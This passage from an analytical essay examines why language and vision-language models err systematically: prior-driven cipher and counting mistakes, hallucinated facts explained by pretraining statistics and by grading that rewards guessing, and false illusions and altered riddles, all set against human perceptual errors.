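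For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, the likelihood is 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for all others, so the prior makes no difference, however strange the correct sentence is. But a neural network learns the cipher from examples, and its estimates are unlikely to be exactly 0 or 1. Several sentences therefore remain possible, and the prior influences the choice between them.

Suppose a model decoding a cipher has two candidate sentences. The correct one is rare and fits the cipher with a likelihood of 0.9. The wrong one fits with a likelihood of only 0.05 but is 100 times likelier as text. The correct sentence scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the wrong one scores 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the wrong sentence has a probability of 5/5.9, or about 85 percent. If the model learns the cipher much better, so that the likelihoods become 0.999 and 0.0005, the scores become 0.999 and 0.05, and the correct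 sentence has a probability of about 95 percent. The prior is as strong as before, but it affects the result less because the model knows the cipher better.

Task frequency should matter because a model sees fewer examples of a rare cipher, so its likelihoods are less accurate and it depends more on the prior, much as a Bayesian observer does when the eye's measurement is poor. If the model had learned nothing about the cipher, every sentence would fit the encoded message equally well, and the prior alone would determine the answer. GPT-4 came close to this on a cipher that shifts each letter by ten places. When given an encoded message about a professor who had founded a university and a newspaper, it decoded the message as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

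The equation describes the problem, not how the network works, but McCoy and colleagues expect a system that has learned to solve the problem to behave roughly as if it did the multiplication.

The example also suggests why the bias might be useful. If the model's initial likelihoods accurately reflect how often it misreads a cipher, preferring the common sentence will be right about 85 percent of the time. Similarly, a driver who has lost track of his plan will usually be right to turn for home. An experiment that uses only rare sentences misses the cases where the bias helps, just as testing the driver only on evenings when he meant to buy fish would miss the evenings when going home was right.

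### The experiments of 2023

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting, multiplication, and giving the birthdays of public figures. They wanted tasks that the models would sometimes get wrong, because a model that is always right can't be more accurate on one kind of example than on another. Most of the tasks can be done with a simple procedure that works equally well on any input. For example, a person who could decode one message by shifting letters could presumably decode any other.

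The researchers used three sets of sentences. The probable set was 100 sentences from Global Voices, a news service. To make the medium-probability set, they used another language model to replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length that kept the sentences more or less grammatical. They then shuffled all but the first and last words of each of those sentences to make the improbable set. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

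Two precautions make the results easier to interpret. Tokens often contain several letters, so the researchers checked that both models could spell; each spelled more than 99 percent of 1,000 words correctly. They also set the models to always choose the most probable next token, so the errors don't come from random sampling.

This is how accurate GPT-4 was in 2023 when the correct answer was probable and when it was improbable:

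| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of thirteen | 51% | 13% |
| Putting a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Joining the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

In the article-swapping task, the question and the answer share most of their words, so an improbable answer comes with an improbable question. The researchers needed extra experiments to conclude that the answer, rather than the question, was probably what mattered. The effect on the acronym task is small, but with 1,000 trials in each condition it is very unlikely to be chance.

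GPT-4 also counted more accurately when the answer was a more common number. Ku and colleagues report that it counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when there were 30 letters and 17 percent of the time when there were 29. People write "30" much more often than "29".

McCoy and colleagues also tested which wrong answers the models gave. They changed one word in each of their probable sentences to a similar but unlikely one, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and put the altered sentences into the cipher. Both models returned the original sentence more often than the correct, altered one, replacing "owl" with "own" and "chanted" with "changed". Output probability therefore predicts part of the content of these errors as well as their number. This makes "Annabeth" for "Annathon" look like one case of a general rule, but it still doesn't explain "Prophetic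 Users".

Other wrong answers break the rule by replacing a common word with a rarer one. When a message in a rare cipher began "This decision was influenced by", GPT-4 began its answer "This decryption was engineered by", although "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". McCoy and colleagues trace the substitution to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and decoding. As in the card player's slip at the copying machine, something recent replaced the right item.

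### Common tasks and rare ones

There are 25 ways to shift the alphabet, and the same method decodes them all. To estimate how often people use each one, McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large public collection of web text. The most common shifts were one, three and thirteen. A shift of one is the natural choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used three, and people on online forums use thirteen to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of probable sentences with a shift of one, 76 percent with a shift of three, and about half with a shift of thirteen. It decoded less than 3 percent with any other shift, including 2 percent with a shift of two.

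Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly translated 39 percent of sentences into Pig Latin, but only 13 percent into "Boar Etruscan", an invented code that adds *-uv* where Pig Latin adds *-ay*. Its accuracy fell from 76 percent to 3 percent when it had to join the second letters of the words in a list instead of the first. It correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, 33 percent of the time, but it never correctly multiplied by 7/5 and added 31.

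The probability of the question usually had little effect on accuracy, as predicted, because a model that has learned a procedure can apply it to unfamiliar text. The exception was birthdays, where GPT-4 gave the right date for 99 percent of the most frequently mentioned people and 23 percent of the least mentioned. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so it must have appeared in the training data for the model to recall it.

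McCoy and colleagues suspect that models sometimes handle a cipher by memorisation, as they would a list of birthdays. GPT-4 encoded probable sentences somewhat better than improbable ones, and it may have memorised the coded forms of familiar words instead of learning to shift letters. If so, it was like Dennett's creature, which has a separate rule for each subject.

A year later, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Across five tasks and five models, output probability made a statistically significant difference in all but two cases. In one of those, Gemini 1.0 decoded no ciphers, so its accuracy could not fall any lower. Unlike the other models, Claude 3 decoded several of the rarer shifts well. It seems to have learned a more general method, but its accuracy still rose sharply at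 a shift of thirteen.

### What reasoning models changed

These results describe models that had to answer immediately. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, o1, by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. This added a second objective to next-token prediction, which made o1 a good test of how much the original objective still mattered.

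In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version of o1 some of the earlier tasks. It did much better than older models on most of them, but output probability still affected its accuracy. On the cipher with a shift of thirteen, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable.

Task frequency at first had almost no effect on o1, which was about as accurate on the rare version of each task as on the common one. But o1 was close to perfect on several tasks, which could have hidden a difference, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word to be sorted began with the letter *i*, o1 was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. When the sentences to be decoded were improbable, it was more accurate with the common cipher shift of thirteen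 than with the rare shift of twelve, although its accuracy on the two shifts had been about equal for probable sentences.

The number of tokens that o1 used before answering is another measure of difficulty. On all four tasks that tested output probability, o1 used more tokens when the answer was improbable. The evidence for task frequency is less consistent. For acronyms, o1 used far more tokens with second letters than with first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same (99.9 and 100 percent). It also used more on the rarer cipher, but about the same number on the common and rare versions of the other three tasks.

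McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the bias might persist when a model reasons step by step. The model generates each step as text, so the steps may drift towards probable wording. Or the model may generate several lines of reasoning and select one because its conclusion sounds plausible.

In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode a text whose correct answer was two nonsense words, "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, but it wrote out its steps. The steps were correct, yet it gave the answer as "ranker zlmqwe". It changed the first word into a similar-looking English word, but got the second word right even though it resembles no English word. A single case proves little, but this is the error we would expect from a bias towards probable text.

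*CipherBank* (2025) is a broader test that includes reasoning models. Its problems use both invented private data, of the sort people might want to encrypt, and structured text such as lines of Shakespeare. Models generally did better on the structured text, and *CipherBank* attributes this to models relying on expectations about language instead of applying the decryption rule. The comparison is less controlled than the one in the 2023 experiments, because a model may have memorised a line of Shakespeare and the two kinds of text also differ in other ways.

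By 2024, reasoning had greatly reduced the effect of task frequency in at least one model, but output probability still had a substantial effect. The exact percentages are specific to that model. A newer model that makes no errors on the same sentences could show the bias only on harder problems or in the length of its reasoning. A model that can write and run a short program may avoid the problem altogether, since the program shifts letters regardless of what they spell. McCoy and colleagues had already noticed, informally, that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better.

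### Why models invent facts

Errors on the birthday task differ in kind from errors on the cipher. If a birthday was not in a model's training data, the model cannot work it out, and the only accurate reply is "I don't know". Models often give a date anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

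Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, which Kalai and colleagues define as a plausible falsehood. They point out that it has little in common with human hallucination. Their main result is a proof that pretraining should produce such falsehoods even if every statement in the training text were true.

It isn't obvious that pretraining can be proved to cause errors, because a model can avoid them by always saying "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from its training text. But neither is a good model of language, since pretraining rewards a model for matching the whole range of text that people write, including text it hasn't seen.

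The proof compares generating statements with an easier task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text and half are plausible falsehoods that the tester picks at random. We can make any language model take this test by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show that

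error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong verdicts) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own output that is above the threshold and the share of real text that is.

Both kinds of wrong verdict can lead to false output. If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E| and will therefore sometimes produce it. If it rejects a truth, some real text lies below the threshold, and a well-calibrated model has to put about as much of its own output there. Each statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones can account for no more than |V|/|E| of the output, and any remaining output below the threshold must be false.

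Birthdays illustrate the formula. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. If a model does no better than chance at judging whether a date is a stranger's birthday, half its judgments will be wrong. The formula then implies that, if the model is well calibrated, nearly all the birthdays it states for such people will be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many people are missing from a model's training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. Suppose a training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of these statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then there is roughly a 20 percent chance that the next birthday anyone mentions will belong to a person the text hasn't covered. The model may have memorised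 all 200 of the dates it saw once, but the method uses them to estimate how many others it never saw.

For facts that follow no pattern, this gives a lower limit on the error rate of a model straight after pretraining. With N statements in the training text, of which a share s are the only ones about their subject, the limit holds with at least 99 percent probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

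If s is 20 percent and N is 100 million, a perfectly calibrated model will get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements, this minimum falls to about 8 percent because the correction for sample size is larger. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about s, so in large samples such a model can't do much better than s.

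For simplicity, the proof assumes that correct answers are random, that each fact can be stated in only one way, and that the training text resembles the questions people will later ask. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors under real conditions. GPT-4's trouble with the birthdays of rarely mentioned people is at least consistent with that expectation.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues deny that invented facts are inevitable, because developers could teach a model to admit ignorance after pretraining, and its error rate could then fall below the limit. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" will never invent a fact. They think models keep guessing because most tests reward it.

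Tests usually give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A test-taker who doesn't know a person's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring by guessing a date, but no chance by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine are graded this way. They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam, except that students also learn outside school that bluffing can be embarrassing.

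"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a threshold of 90 percent, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is exactly 90 percent sure can expect to gain 0.9 points and lose 0.9 by answering, so answering improves its expected score only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

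This part of the argument is weaker than the proof. It shows that a developer who wants high scores has a reason to build a model that guesses, but its evidence is a survey of tests. An experiment that trained the same model under both kinds of grading would show how much the grading contributes.

### A lawful rate with arbitrary content

Some errors, such as invented birthdays, are predictable in how often they occur but not in which wrong answer appears. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text predicts how often a model will be wrong. The theory can't predict which date the model will give, because it treats the correct dates themselves as random. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for the same birthday.

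If models favour probable text here too, they should give frequently mentioned dates, perhaps including 1 January, more often than others. Three answers are far too few to test this.

The cipher errors are systematic in a stronger sense, because the theory predicts the answer "own" for "owl". They are also closer to human slips. GPT-4 decoded many sentences with a shift of thirteen correctly, so it had at least some of the ability that it failed to use on the others. A model that invents a stranger's birthday has no such ability, so its error is not a slip and is more like the guess of Kalai's bluffing student.

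This bears on the fourth premise of the argument from human precedent, because the model's readiness to supply a date and its choice of date have different explanations. The readiness comes from something the model does well, which is producing text that matches what people write. Biographies give dates of birth, so a model that never gave one would be a worse model of biographies. The choice of date is arbitrary, because any other wrong date would have matched the training text equally well.

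### Rare or simply difficult?

McCoy and colleagues give several replies to the objection that rare tasks and improbable sentences are harder for everyone, for reasons unrelated to frequency. On this view, shuffled sentences are harder because they lack grammar, and second letters simply take more effort to find than first letters.

Shift ciphers are the clearest example. GPT-4 scored 76 percent with a shift of three but only 2 percent with a shift of two, which should have been easier if the difficulty came from counting. With a shift of thirteen, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because thirteen is half of the alphabet's 26 letters. Yet GPT-4 decoded probable sentences correctly 51 percent of the time and encoded them correctly only 21 percent of the time. The sentences were equally ordinary in both tasks, but GPT-4 had to produce ordinary English only when decoding.

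Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted correctly 80 percent of the time on the first and 32 percent on the second. For numbers, descending order appears only about one and a half times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 scored 80 and 82 percent. The effects of output probability remained when the researchers used statistical models to control for the length of questions and answers.

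These replies deal well with the idea that rare tasks take more steps, but they can't fully separate frequency from difficulty, because lack of practice is one thing that makes a task difficult. Most people would find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, most likely because they have hardly ever done it. This doesn't count against McCoy and colleagues, who claim that practice matters.

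McCoy and colleagues cite research finding that people also do better on tasks they have practised and process probable sentences more easily. They suspect that practice and probability affect people less than the models they tested, because people can use working memory to apply a rule step by step. But they say no one can be confident of this until people and models have done the same tasks under the same conditions.

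McCoy and colleagues counted frequencies in C4 because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training text, which may differ from C4. A shift of thirteen is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. A better test, like the retraining of MotionNet, would be to train two models on texts that differ only in how often one cipher appears, and check whether the model that saw it less often makes more errors on it.

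### The wrong objective?

Another objection accepts that training explains the errors but denies that next-token prediction is the part responsible, since developers now do much more after pretraining than they did in 2023. McCoy and colleagues reply that their approach accounts for this because it calls for considering everything that has shaped a system. On that view, o1 improved because OpenAI trained it to reason, and it remained sensitive to probability because it had presumably also learned to predict text.

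The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If training for reasoning had removed the effect of output probability, the same approach could have explained that too. Defenders of Bayesian models of perception face the same criticism, and in both cases it can be answered by predicting results before anyone has seen them. The 2023 predictions about ciphers did well by that standard. A comparable test for newer models would be to predict how much the effect shrinks as developers add more reinforcement learning.

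Both groups also doubt that next-token prediction is essential to these errors. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models the probabilities of text to favour probable answers, and any system that learns statistically to do better on common tasks. Kalai and colleagues prove their result for every method of learning the distribution of a language, and they reject the idea that producing one word at a time is to blame, since people also speak one word at a time. In both accounts, the more general cause is that a system has learned what text is usually like and is then asked for unusual text or for a fact it never saw.

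## When learned expectations override the evidence

When GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own", it replaced the correct word with a more likely one. Human vision can make a similar mistake with faces. In the hollow-mask illusion, people look at the concave inside of a mask from a couple of metres away, and most see an ordinary face bulging towards them. People still see this when they have just held the mask and know that it is hollow.

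The usual explanation for why a hollow mask looks like a normal face is that people have seen thousands of faces, and all of them bulged outwards. Suppose a viewer starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that a face bulges, and the slight difference between the two eyes' views is 100 times more likely if the face is hollow. The odds are still 100 to 1 that it bulges. As the viewer walks closer, the two views differ more. If the difference becomes 100,000 times more likely for a hollow face, the odds become 10 to 1 that the face is hollow. Real viewers do see the hollow once they are near enough.

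Illusions of this kind are weaker in some people with schizophrenia. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* (Notredame, Pins and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments on depth inversion, a laboratory version in which each eye usually gets the picture meant for the other, so that an object should look hollow. People with schizophrenia were generally less susceptible than others, and so were volunteers who had gone without sleep. In one study, ten patients were less susceptible during their first week in hospital, but the difference was no longer significant shortly before they went home. Poor attention or motivation are unlikely to make people more accurate, so these results fit the idea that the illusion depends on a healthy process. Showing that the illusion is a by-product of an adaptive process would also require evidence that people who resist it see ordinary objects less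 well.

### Counting what is usually there

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models count what is in a picture or give the canonical answer, the one that is usually right. The researchers used an image generator to make realistic pictures of familiar subjects, then had it change only the number of one part. The altered pictures include a parrot with four legs, a car with six wheels and a Starbucks logo with two crowns. The researchers checked every picture by hand and ended up with 554 pairs covering 379 subjects. They kept most of the numbers small because models count large numbers of things badly, and they wanted errors that came from expectation.

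Sixteen models answered multiple-choice questions such as "How many legs does this parrot have?" Their average accuracy was 91.6 percent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, with 96.9 percent, but only 47.5 percent on the altered ones. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored highest on the altered pictures, with 64.6 percent.

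The models gave the canonical number for 39.1 percent of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4 percent, so 77 percent of their errors were canonical answers. Each question had three wrong options, so a model that chose among them at random would have picked the canonical one a third of the time. The results were similar when the models had to give a number without seeing any options.

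The human scores somewhat overstate people's accuracy. Twenty-five people saw each picture for up to 25 seconds, and the researchers scored only the majority's answer, so a picture counted as correct even if ten people miscounted. Everyone had also passed a trial with ten pictures, six of them altered, so they knew that odd pictures might appear. A fairer comparison is with models that had received a warning. Those models averaged 53.8 percent, still more than 40 points below people.

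The models gave the usual number for 73 percent of the altered bugs but only 9 percent of the altered houses. Nearly all beetles have six legs, whereas real cottages vary in how many chimneys they have, so a bias towards the usual number should be stronger for beetles. But bugs also have more parts to count, and accuracy on altered pictures was 69 percent when the right answer was two and 20 percent when it was seven or more. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the models did worse on bugs because the expectation was stronger or because the counting was harder.

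The models wrongly gave the canonical number for about 65 percent of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22 to 36 percent of those with a part added. Bayes' rule may explain the difference. A picture that shows three legs could be of a four-legged animal with one leg hidden, but a picture that clearly shows five could not. The researchers made sure the edited areas were fully visible, but a model may have learned from ordinary photographs that missing legs are usually hidden.

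### Warnings, blurring and reasoning

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models rely more on the picture. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the models recognised the parrot from the picture and didn't need its name to recall how many legs it should have. Four other changes helped a little:

| Change | Models tested | Accuracy on altered pictures | Share of canonical answers |
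|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that pictures may be altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Increasing attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

Blurring the altered pictures makes the subject harder to recognise, and the models then give the canonical answer less often. This is close to a test of whether the error is an adaptive by-product, meaning a side effect of a process that normally helps. A complete test would also blur the ordinary pictures, where the models should do worse if recognition normally helps them. Blurring is also a weak intervention, since the shape of a leg or feather can be enough to identify a bird. The reasoning result comes from one run of four models, none of them among the largest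 available, so it is weak evidence of how much reasoning would help a stronger model.

The last row of the table concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes to the next stage of processing. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and processes each one much like a token. In the two models that Alzahrani and colleagues examined, the parts being counted received more attention when the answer was correct, by 35 percent in one model and 20 percent in the other. That could be because some pictures were clearer, which would both attract attention and make counting easier.

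The researchers therefore increased the attention artificially, and accuracy rose in all 14 models they tried. The change added no information to the image, so at least some of the evidence needed for a correct answer was already inside the models but had too little influence. The size of the gain is less certain because the researchers tried twelve settings for each model and reported the best result, which they describe as an upper bound. Even with the best settings, most of the errors remained.

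### Whether a closer look helps

People can dispel the hollow-mask illusion by walking up to the mask. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models also benefit from a closer look. Its test set, PriVE-Bench, includes pictures with missing parts or unusual counts, altered logos, everyday objects with the wrong features, and brain scans in which the tumour comes from a different type of scan. The prompts made the task harder by reminding the models of the usual fact before asking about the picture. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.3 percent on original pictures and 46.7 percent on altered ones. For 51.3 percent of the altered pictures, it gave the answer that is usually right.

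The researchers then added an enlarged or cropped view of the relevant part of the picture. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 points from the enlarged view, and GPT-5 gained 4.5 from the cropped one. Five of the six open models did worse with either view, and the sixth gained at most half a point. The enlarged view lowered average accuracy on counting by 3.1 points. Showing the models the original picture next to the altered one helped seven of the eight, by up to 11.4 points.

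A closer view should help much more if the model can't make out a detail than if it detects the detail but gives it too little weight. The results for the open models fit the second explanation better, although an extra picture may also confuse a small model. The researchers, who knew where to look, supplied all the views. A model that chooses where to zoom might do better, because it could keep zooming until it reached high confidence, or worse, because it might never detect that anything was odd.

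### When the picture wins

Expectation doesn't always override the picture. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured photographs of everyday objects, such as a strawberry turned blue, and asked three fairly small models questions like "What color is this strawberry?" The models named the altered colours correctly 82 to 84 percent of the time, almost as often as the original ones. Most of their errors were confusions between similar shades, such as gold and orange.

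The models had trouble with a different question, "What color are most strawberries?" They answered this type of question correctly 84 to 87 percent of the time when shown a picture of a red strawberry. When the strawberry was blue, their accuracy fell to between 38 and 47 percent, and they often answered "blue". One blue strawberry is weak evidence about the color of most strawberries, so the models gave too much weight to the picture and too little to what they had learned.

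Models followed the picture for colour but their expectations for number, and a likely reason is that the visual evidence about colour is more reliable. Any patch of a blue strawberry shows its colour, whereas counting legs requires a model to find each leg and keep track of those it has already counted. A Bayesian observer would therefore give the evidence about colour more weight. The wording of the questions doesn't explain the difference, since both studies asked about "this" object. Nor does progress in AI, since the newer models did worse on number than the older ones did on colour. The reliability explanation would be easy to test by altering the colour and the number of parts in the same pictures and asking the same models about both.

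Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the parts of a model that settle such conflicts. They tested five models from three families on the recoloured pictures. A model's attention mechanism consists of many units called heads. The researchers ran each model with a question about the picture and with a question about what is usual, then copied each head's output from one run into the other, in both directions, to see which heads changed the answer. Only 2.5 to 4.8 percent of heads had a strong effect in either direction.

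Lietzow and colleagues then switched off the attention heads that promoted the correct answer to each question. They used only pictures on which the model had answered both questions correctly. Switching off the heads changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers about what is usual, but fewer than 8 percent of the answers about the picture. They conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from general knowledge instead. Some of those heads direct the flow of information, and others, later in the network, supply the answer word.

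The experiment doesn't explain why models miscount legs, because it tested models that were asked for general knowledge, whereas the models in CounterCount gave general knowledge when asked about a picture. If the same heads cause the miscounting, switching them off should make a model count an altered animal's legs more accurately. If it doesn't, number and colour probably depend on different mechanisms. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their result may also partly reflect how models handle the word "usually".

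### Pictures that only look like illusions

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten famous illusions so that each still resembled the original but no longer contained a trick. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, one line is plainly much longer than the other. His version of the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit shows an ordinary duck. He gave these pictures to eight models, together with the real illusions and some simple controls.

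The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, recognised most of the real illusions, but they also described most of the false ones and some of the controls as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all the false illusions as real. The five weaker models did poorly on all three types of picture, so their answers are not very informative. Ullman concludes that the leading models were probably matching each picture to similar ones from their training. If so, their success on the real illusions is not evidence that they see as people do.

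The study used only ten false illusions, which is enough to show that the error exists but too few to measure how common it is. It is also nearly two years old, and the closest thing to a retest is *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), which gave 25 illusions to two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, with reasoning on and off. It included control pictures in which the two things being compared really differed by 10 percent. Haiku without reasoning chose the larger one 77 percent of the time, and in the other three settings the models chose it at least 99 percent of the time. A model that called every familiar-looking figure an illusion would have done badly on these controls, although they weren't Ullman's pictures.

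The same study tested the models on the real illusions with different questions. When asked about the physical facts, the models gave the illusory answer at most 13 percent of the time, and Sonnet less than 1 percent. When asked how the figure looks, they gave the illusory answer 71 to 89 percent of the time, even after the prompt had stated the truth. A person who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion would likewise say that the lines are equal but look unequal. However, a model could have learned from books and websites how these figures look to people. The study found an effect driven by the picture itself in 16 of the 25 illusions for Sonnet with reasoning, and in only six for Haiku without it.

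### Famous puzzles made easy

Models make the same kind of error with text alone. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days, and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no puzzle to solve.

The researchers wrote 30 such pairs and gave each item ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning switched off. A hundred people each answered six items on paper.

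| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, with the smallest drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 90.8 percent of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the models responded as if a trick that had been removed were still there.

To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced as many as 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. If a model had memorised a riddle, its odds of solving the original were 43 percent higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24 percent lower. We would expect this pattern from an adaptive by-product, because memory that usually helps would do harm in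 unusual cases. However, the finding is a correlation, and memorised riddles may differ from the others in other ways.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 97 well-known puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. In one of them, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the numbers by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two numbers either stays the same or changes by three. For only one colour to remain, the other two numbers must both reach zero, so they must start out equal or differ by a multiple of three. But 13, 15 and 17 differ by two or four.

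The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. Models that did well on the original puzzles tended to fail on these easier versions, often reusing steps from the harder solution. Malek and colleagues then disguised 64 of the easy versions, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans who change teams. Every model did better on the disguised versions. The models could therefore handle the logic, and the resemblance to a famous puzzle was part of what misled them. The tested models included reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, so reasoning had not removed the problem by 2025.

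*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports the same error with the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant is more likely to win by switching to the remaining door. Several models still recommended switching in an altered version where it is better to stay.

### How the failures score on the five senses

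| Sense | Canonical counts | Altered puzzles | False illusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Unclear, because averages don't show whether the same pictures fail each time | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear |
| Lawful | Yes: most wrong answers are the usual number, and missing parts mislead more than added ones | Yes: most wrong answers to riddles look for the missing trick | Partly: the wrong answer is predictable, but nobody varied the resemblance step by step |
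| Shared | Yes: all 16 models did worse on altered pictures | Yes: all nine models did worse on altered riddles | By the three leading models of 2024 |
| Persistent | Largely: a warning prevents few of the errors | Unclear, since the riddle prompts gave no warning | Unclear |
| Adaptive by-product | Plausible: the usual number is nearly always right | Better supported: memorised riddles help on the original and hurt on the altered version | Plausible: most pictures that look like famous illusions are illusions |

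The wrong answer here is usually predictable, unlike an invented birthday, so different models are likely to make the same error. If two models both miscount a part, and each has a 77 percent chance of giving the usual number, they will both give that number at least 59 percent of the time (0.77² ≈ 0.59), even if their errors are otherwise unrelated.

The main argument for calling the counting errors by-products is that a program that recognised the animal and never counted would score 100 percent on CounterCount's ordinary pictures, which is better than the models did. Outside the laboratory, it would be wrong only about the rare animal with a missing leg. But people seldom ask how many legs a dog has unless something looks odd, so a strategy that works well on the training data may work much less well on users' questions.

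### Errors that people don't make

Few people would count four legs on a five-legged dog after looking at it for several seconds. This difference from models does little to undermine the fourth premise of the argument from human precedent, which requires that models' errors have the same kind of explanation as ours. Errors with the same kind of explanation can still differ. For example, a Bayesian observer will count five legs if it sees them clearly and fall back on the expected four if it sees them poorly. Similarly, pet dogs may not see the Müller-Lyer illusion, but nobody takes that as evidence that they have no beliefs.

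The riddles may be an example of learned expectations overriding the evidence. People did badly on the originals, often because they took the words literally, which is the right way to take most questions. The models did badly on the altered versions because they answered as if there were a trick, as there is in most texts that read like riddles. Both applied a habit that usually works, although only 57.6 percent of people's errors on the originals came from taking the words literally.

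People might also make the models' errors more often if they knew the original riddles as well as the models do. Most of the participants evidently didn't know them, since they solved only half of the originals, and the researchers excluded the few answers from people who did. A closer comparison would use people who know the originals by heart. The Moses illusion suggests that some of them would give the familiar answer without noticing the change. Ullman also accepts that someone who knows a famous illusion might glance at the false version and call it an illusion, but he thinks they would see their mistake if they looked more closely.

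The comparison with people is weakest at that second look. Someone who sees the hollow mask as an ordinary face can still say that it is hollow, so the illusion needn't give him a false belief. In CounterCount, however, the wrong number is the model's final answer. The models also differ from a person who says "four" without looking at the dog, because that person would look and count if we warned him that some of the pictures had been altered. The same warning raised the models' accuracy by 4.3 points when they were getting about half the altered pictures wrong, so it removed fewer than one in ten of their errors.

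## Errors that come from how a system is built

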